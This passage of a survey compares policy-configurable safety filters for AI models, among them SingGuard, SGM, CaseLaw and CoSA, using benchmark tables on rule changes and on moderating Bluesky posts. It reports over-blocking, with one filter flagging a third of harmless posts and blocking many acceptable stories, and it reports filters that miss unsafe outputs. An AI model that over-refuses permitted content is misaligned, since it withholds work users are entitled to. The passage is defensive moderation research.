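A filter is a separate model that checks a request or an answer and can block it. Many filters learn a fixed list of harms during training. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes one that takes the current rules as input, along with the text, images or both that it checks. It can check the content against the rules one at a time and decide whether the content breaks each rule, obeys it or falls outside it. If the content breaks any rule, the filter labels it unsafe and names the rule. Content that no current rule covers should pass, so deleting a ban should be enough to lift it. The Configurable Safety Reward Model, by contrast, still flagged most violations of a rule after researchers deleted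 that rule.

To teach the filter to depend on the rules, the researchers showed it the same content under different policies. They widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption or wrote a new rule, then relabeled the content. The filter can give its verdict immediately, reason through the rules first, or reason only when it isn't confident in its initial verdict. During reinforcement learning, the researchers left the initial verdict out of the update, because the filter could otherwise learn to write reasoning that merely justified that verdict.

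Their benchmark includes 2,000 cases with altered rules. The standard rules ban the content in half of the cases and allow it in the other half, and the altered rules reverse that verdict for half of each group. Every case also includes one or two irrelevant rules as distractions. In tests with changing policies, SingGuard's average accuracy with reasoning was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. SingGuard's average F1 on the main text and image tests with fixed rules was between 0.87 and 0.91. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that following a changed rule is much harder than recognising familiar harms. Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the labels, since language models wrote and checked the altered rules.

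### Filters trained from a written specification

Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *SGM*, use the written rules to produce training data instead of giving them to the filter at run time. They started with 17 specifications, including ones on age-appropriate content, general safety, religion, diet, medical and financial advice, and neutrality. Language models wrote 27,027 prompts that might lead to violations. Ordinary models then wrote answers that followed the rules, and models without safety training wrote answers that broke them. A panel of language models scored the answers from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers trained small filters, with 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, to predict the panel's average score.

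One filter can score an answer on all 17 specifications at once. Its average error was 0.38 points, compared with 0.40 for separate filters, so combining the controls in one scorer did not reduce accuracy. General models had more trouble with many rules at once. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen compliant answer above a randomly chosen violation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

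| Scorer | One specification at a time | All 17 together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, rules in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, rules in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 27B, rules in the prompt | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Trained filter, 2 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The general models sometimes applied ordinary standards instead of the policy. When the policy banned pork, they often gave high compliance scores to lasagne recipes that contained it.

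The comparison favours the trained filters, because their training and test scores came from the same panel of judges. On four public safety benchmarks, where they don't have that advantage, the larger trained filter had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the best existing filter. The drop from the first column to the second doesn't depend on the trained filters, though, and it supports checking the rules one at a time, as SingGuard can.

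A publisher could use this method to build a filter for age-appropriate stories without collecting any labels by hand. But the trained filter doesn't read the specification, so the publisher would have to generate new data and retrain it each time a rule is redefined.

### Changing the precedents instead of the rules

A filter can also follow past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, that stores labelled posts as precedents. A model called NoteCap reduces a new post to its topic, main claim, style of expression and the original phrases most likely to matter. A second model turns this summary into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The system then finds the 16 nearest precedents in a library of up to 40,000.

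Each precedent votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity varies by precedent and is stricter for those with subtle risks. The label with the most votes wins, and if no precedent qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator. When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected precedents and relabel them, without having to retrain either model.

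The researchers collected 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk, and kept 5,000 for testing. They then exempted some content, such as legal information and factual discussion of one individual, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table averages the results over the four levels. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging to a level that were assigned to it.

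| Method | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| The same model with precedents under their old labels | 64.9% | 64.9% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw with updated precedents | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points after the change, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 or 12. However, Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels. If a model with 77% recall kept giving the old answers and a fifth of the labels changed, its recall would fall to about 61%, plus a few points for old mistakes that happened to match the new labels. The fine-tuned model's 65.6% is close to what we would expect without retraining. The experiment therefore shows that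 relabelling precedents works, but not that it works better than retraining on the new labels.

Using a library of precedents doesn't avoid the relabelling either. If a fifth of the library changed, as in the whole dataset, moderators would have to correct about 8,000 precedents. Reducing the library from 40,000 precedents to 1,000 lowered the average F1 from 83.8% to 64.0%. The average F1 also fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest.

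All the exemptions lowered a post's risk level, so the experiment didn't test a new ban. With a ban, NoteCap's summary might leave out the detail that the new rule depends on. For example, if the summary of a story omitted the name of the child's school, relabelling precedents could not enable the system to detect it.

### Moderation under Bluesky's rules

These studies mostly use tests designed by the same people who built the systems. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its own rules. A quarter of the posts were a random sample, of which only 2.7% broke a rule. The table shows how well models found those violations. Except in the first row, each model had the full rules in its prompt.

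| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, with its own list of harms | Fixed-list filter | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed-list filter | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | General | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Policy-reading filter | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | General | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 | General | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

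Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's rules than with its own list of harms, but still worse than Llama 4, the general model the study paired it with. The gap was similar on DynaBench, the previous section's benchmark of logically harder rules, where an older Llama Guard did far worse than a general Llama model with the rules in its prompt. Training a filter on one list of harms seems to make it worse at applying a different one.

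Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, but it flagged 34% of the random posts. If the publisher's assistant wrote 1,000 stories and 27 broke a rule, a filter with Shieldstral's error rates would catch 26 of them and block about 316 acceptable stories. A filter with Gemini's error rates would catch 18 and block about 15 acceptable stories.

On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which broke its rules, Shieldstral and Mistral both had an F1 of 0.91. Excessive flagging therefore has little effect on F1 when most of the test posts are violations. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test SingGuard, so we don't know whether it also flags too many posts. Their random sample contained only about 27 violations, too few to separate models with similar recall. Llama Guard is also mainly meant to check conversations with AI models, not social media posts.

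Adding each label's specific scope and exceptions to its short description roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Replacing these detailed rules with ten past moderation decisions per label hardly changed Gemini's F1 (0.59 compared with 0.60), but it made Gemma 4, an open model, process posts about 6.5 times more slowly. In the CaseLaw experiment, which involved judging four degrees of hostility, written rules did much worse than precedents. Precedents may be more useful when a policy depends on distinctions that are hard to put into words.

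A policy may not give a single correct answer, even to a capable model. When Gemma 4 and another general model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Clearer rules might fix this problem, though better training can't. Majumdar and colleagues didn't change the rules over time, and they leave the effect of such changes as an open question.

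### What a filter can't do

A filter can block bad answers without making the answering model more likely to write good ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this by replacing every flagged answer with a refusal. In the table, a "perfect" filter is the GPT-4o judge that also scored the test, so it catches every answer that counts as unsafe. The figures are for familiar configurations.

| Answering model | Filter | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
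|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, configuration in the prompt | None | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama, configuration in the prompt | Perfect | 23.7% | 0% |
| Llama after CoSA training | None | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama after CoSA training | The same model | 45.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama after CoSA training | Perfect | 52.0% | 0% |

The perfect filter removed every unsafe answer from the original Llama but left the share of good answers at 23.7%, and only training the answering model raised that share. In the first section's example, where 10% of stories are both popular and suitable, a perfect filter would give the child a refusal nine times out of ten. The publisher could have the model try again after each rejection, which would require the extra generation calculated earlier.

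Real filters also block good answers. When the trained Llama filtered its own answers, it blocked about three good ones for every unsafe one. A model that does not follow the rules when writing may also fail to apply them when checking. A Llama model with its safety training removed gave helpful but unsafe answers 34.3% of the time, and using it as its own filter did not change that rate.

Still, a cautious publisher may benefit more from a good enough filter than from a model that answers better. On CoSApien, a Llama version without the usual safety tuning had a CoSA-Score of 0.580 when human annotators filtered its answers, almost the same as the CoSA-trained model's 0.597 without a filter. The filtered model gave no unsafe answers, while 8% of the CoSA-trained model's answers were unsafe. However, when the Llama version without safety tuning used its own automatic filter, its share of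 unsafe answers fell only from 23.5% to 19.0%.

The best place for a new rule therefore depends on whether the rule bans something or allows it. A filter can enforce a ban on naming schools as soon as it can recognise violations, even if the answering model has no information about the ban, though some children will get refusals instead of stories. If the publisher decides to allow stories about a grandparent's death, changing the filter lets such stories through, but the answering model must also write them instead of refusing.
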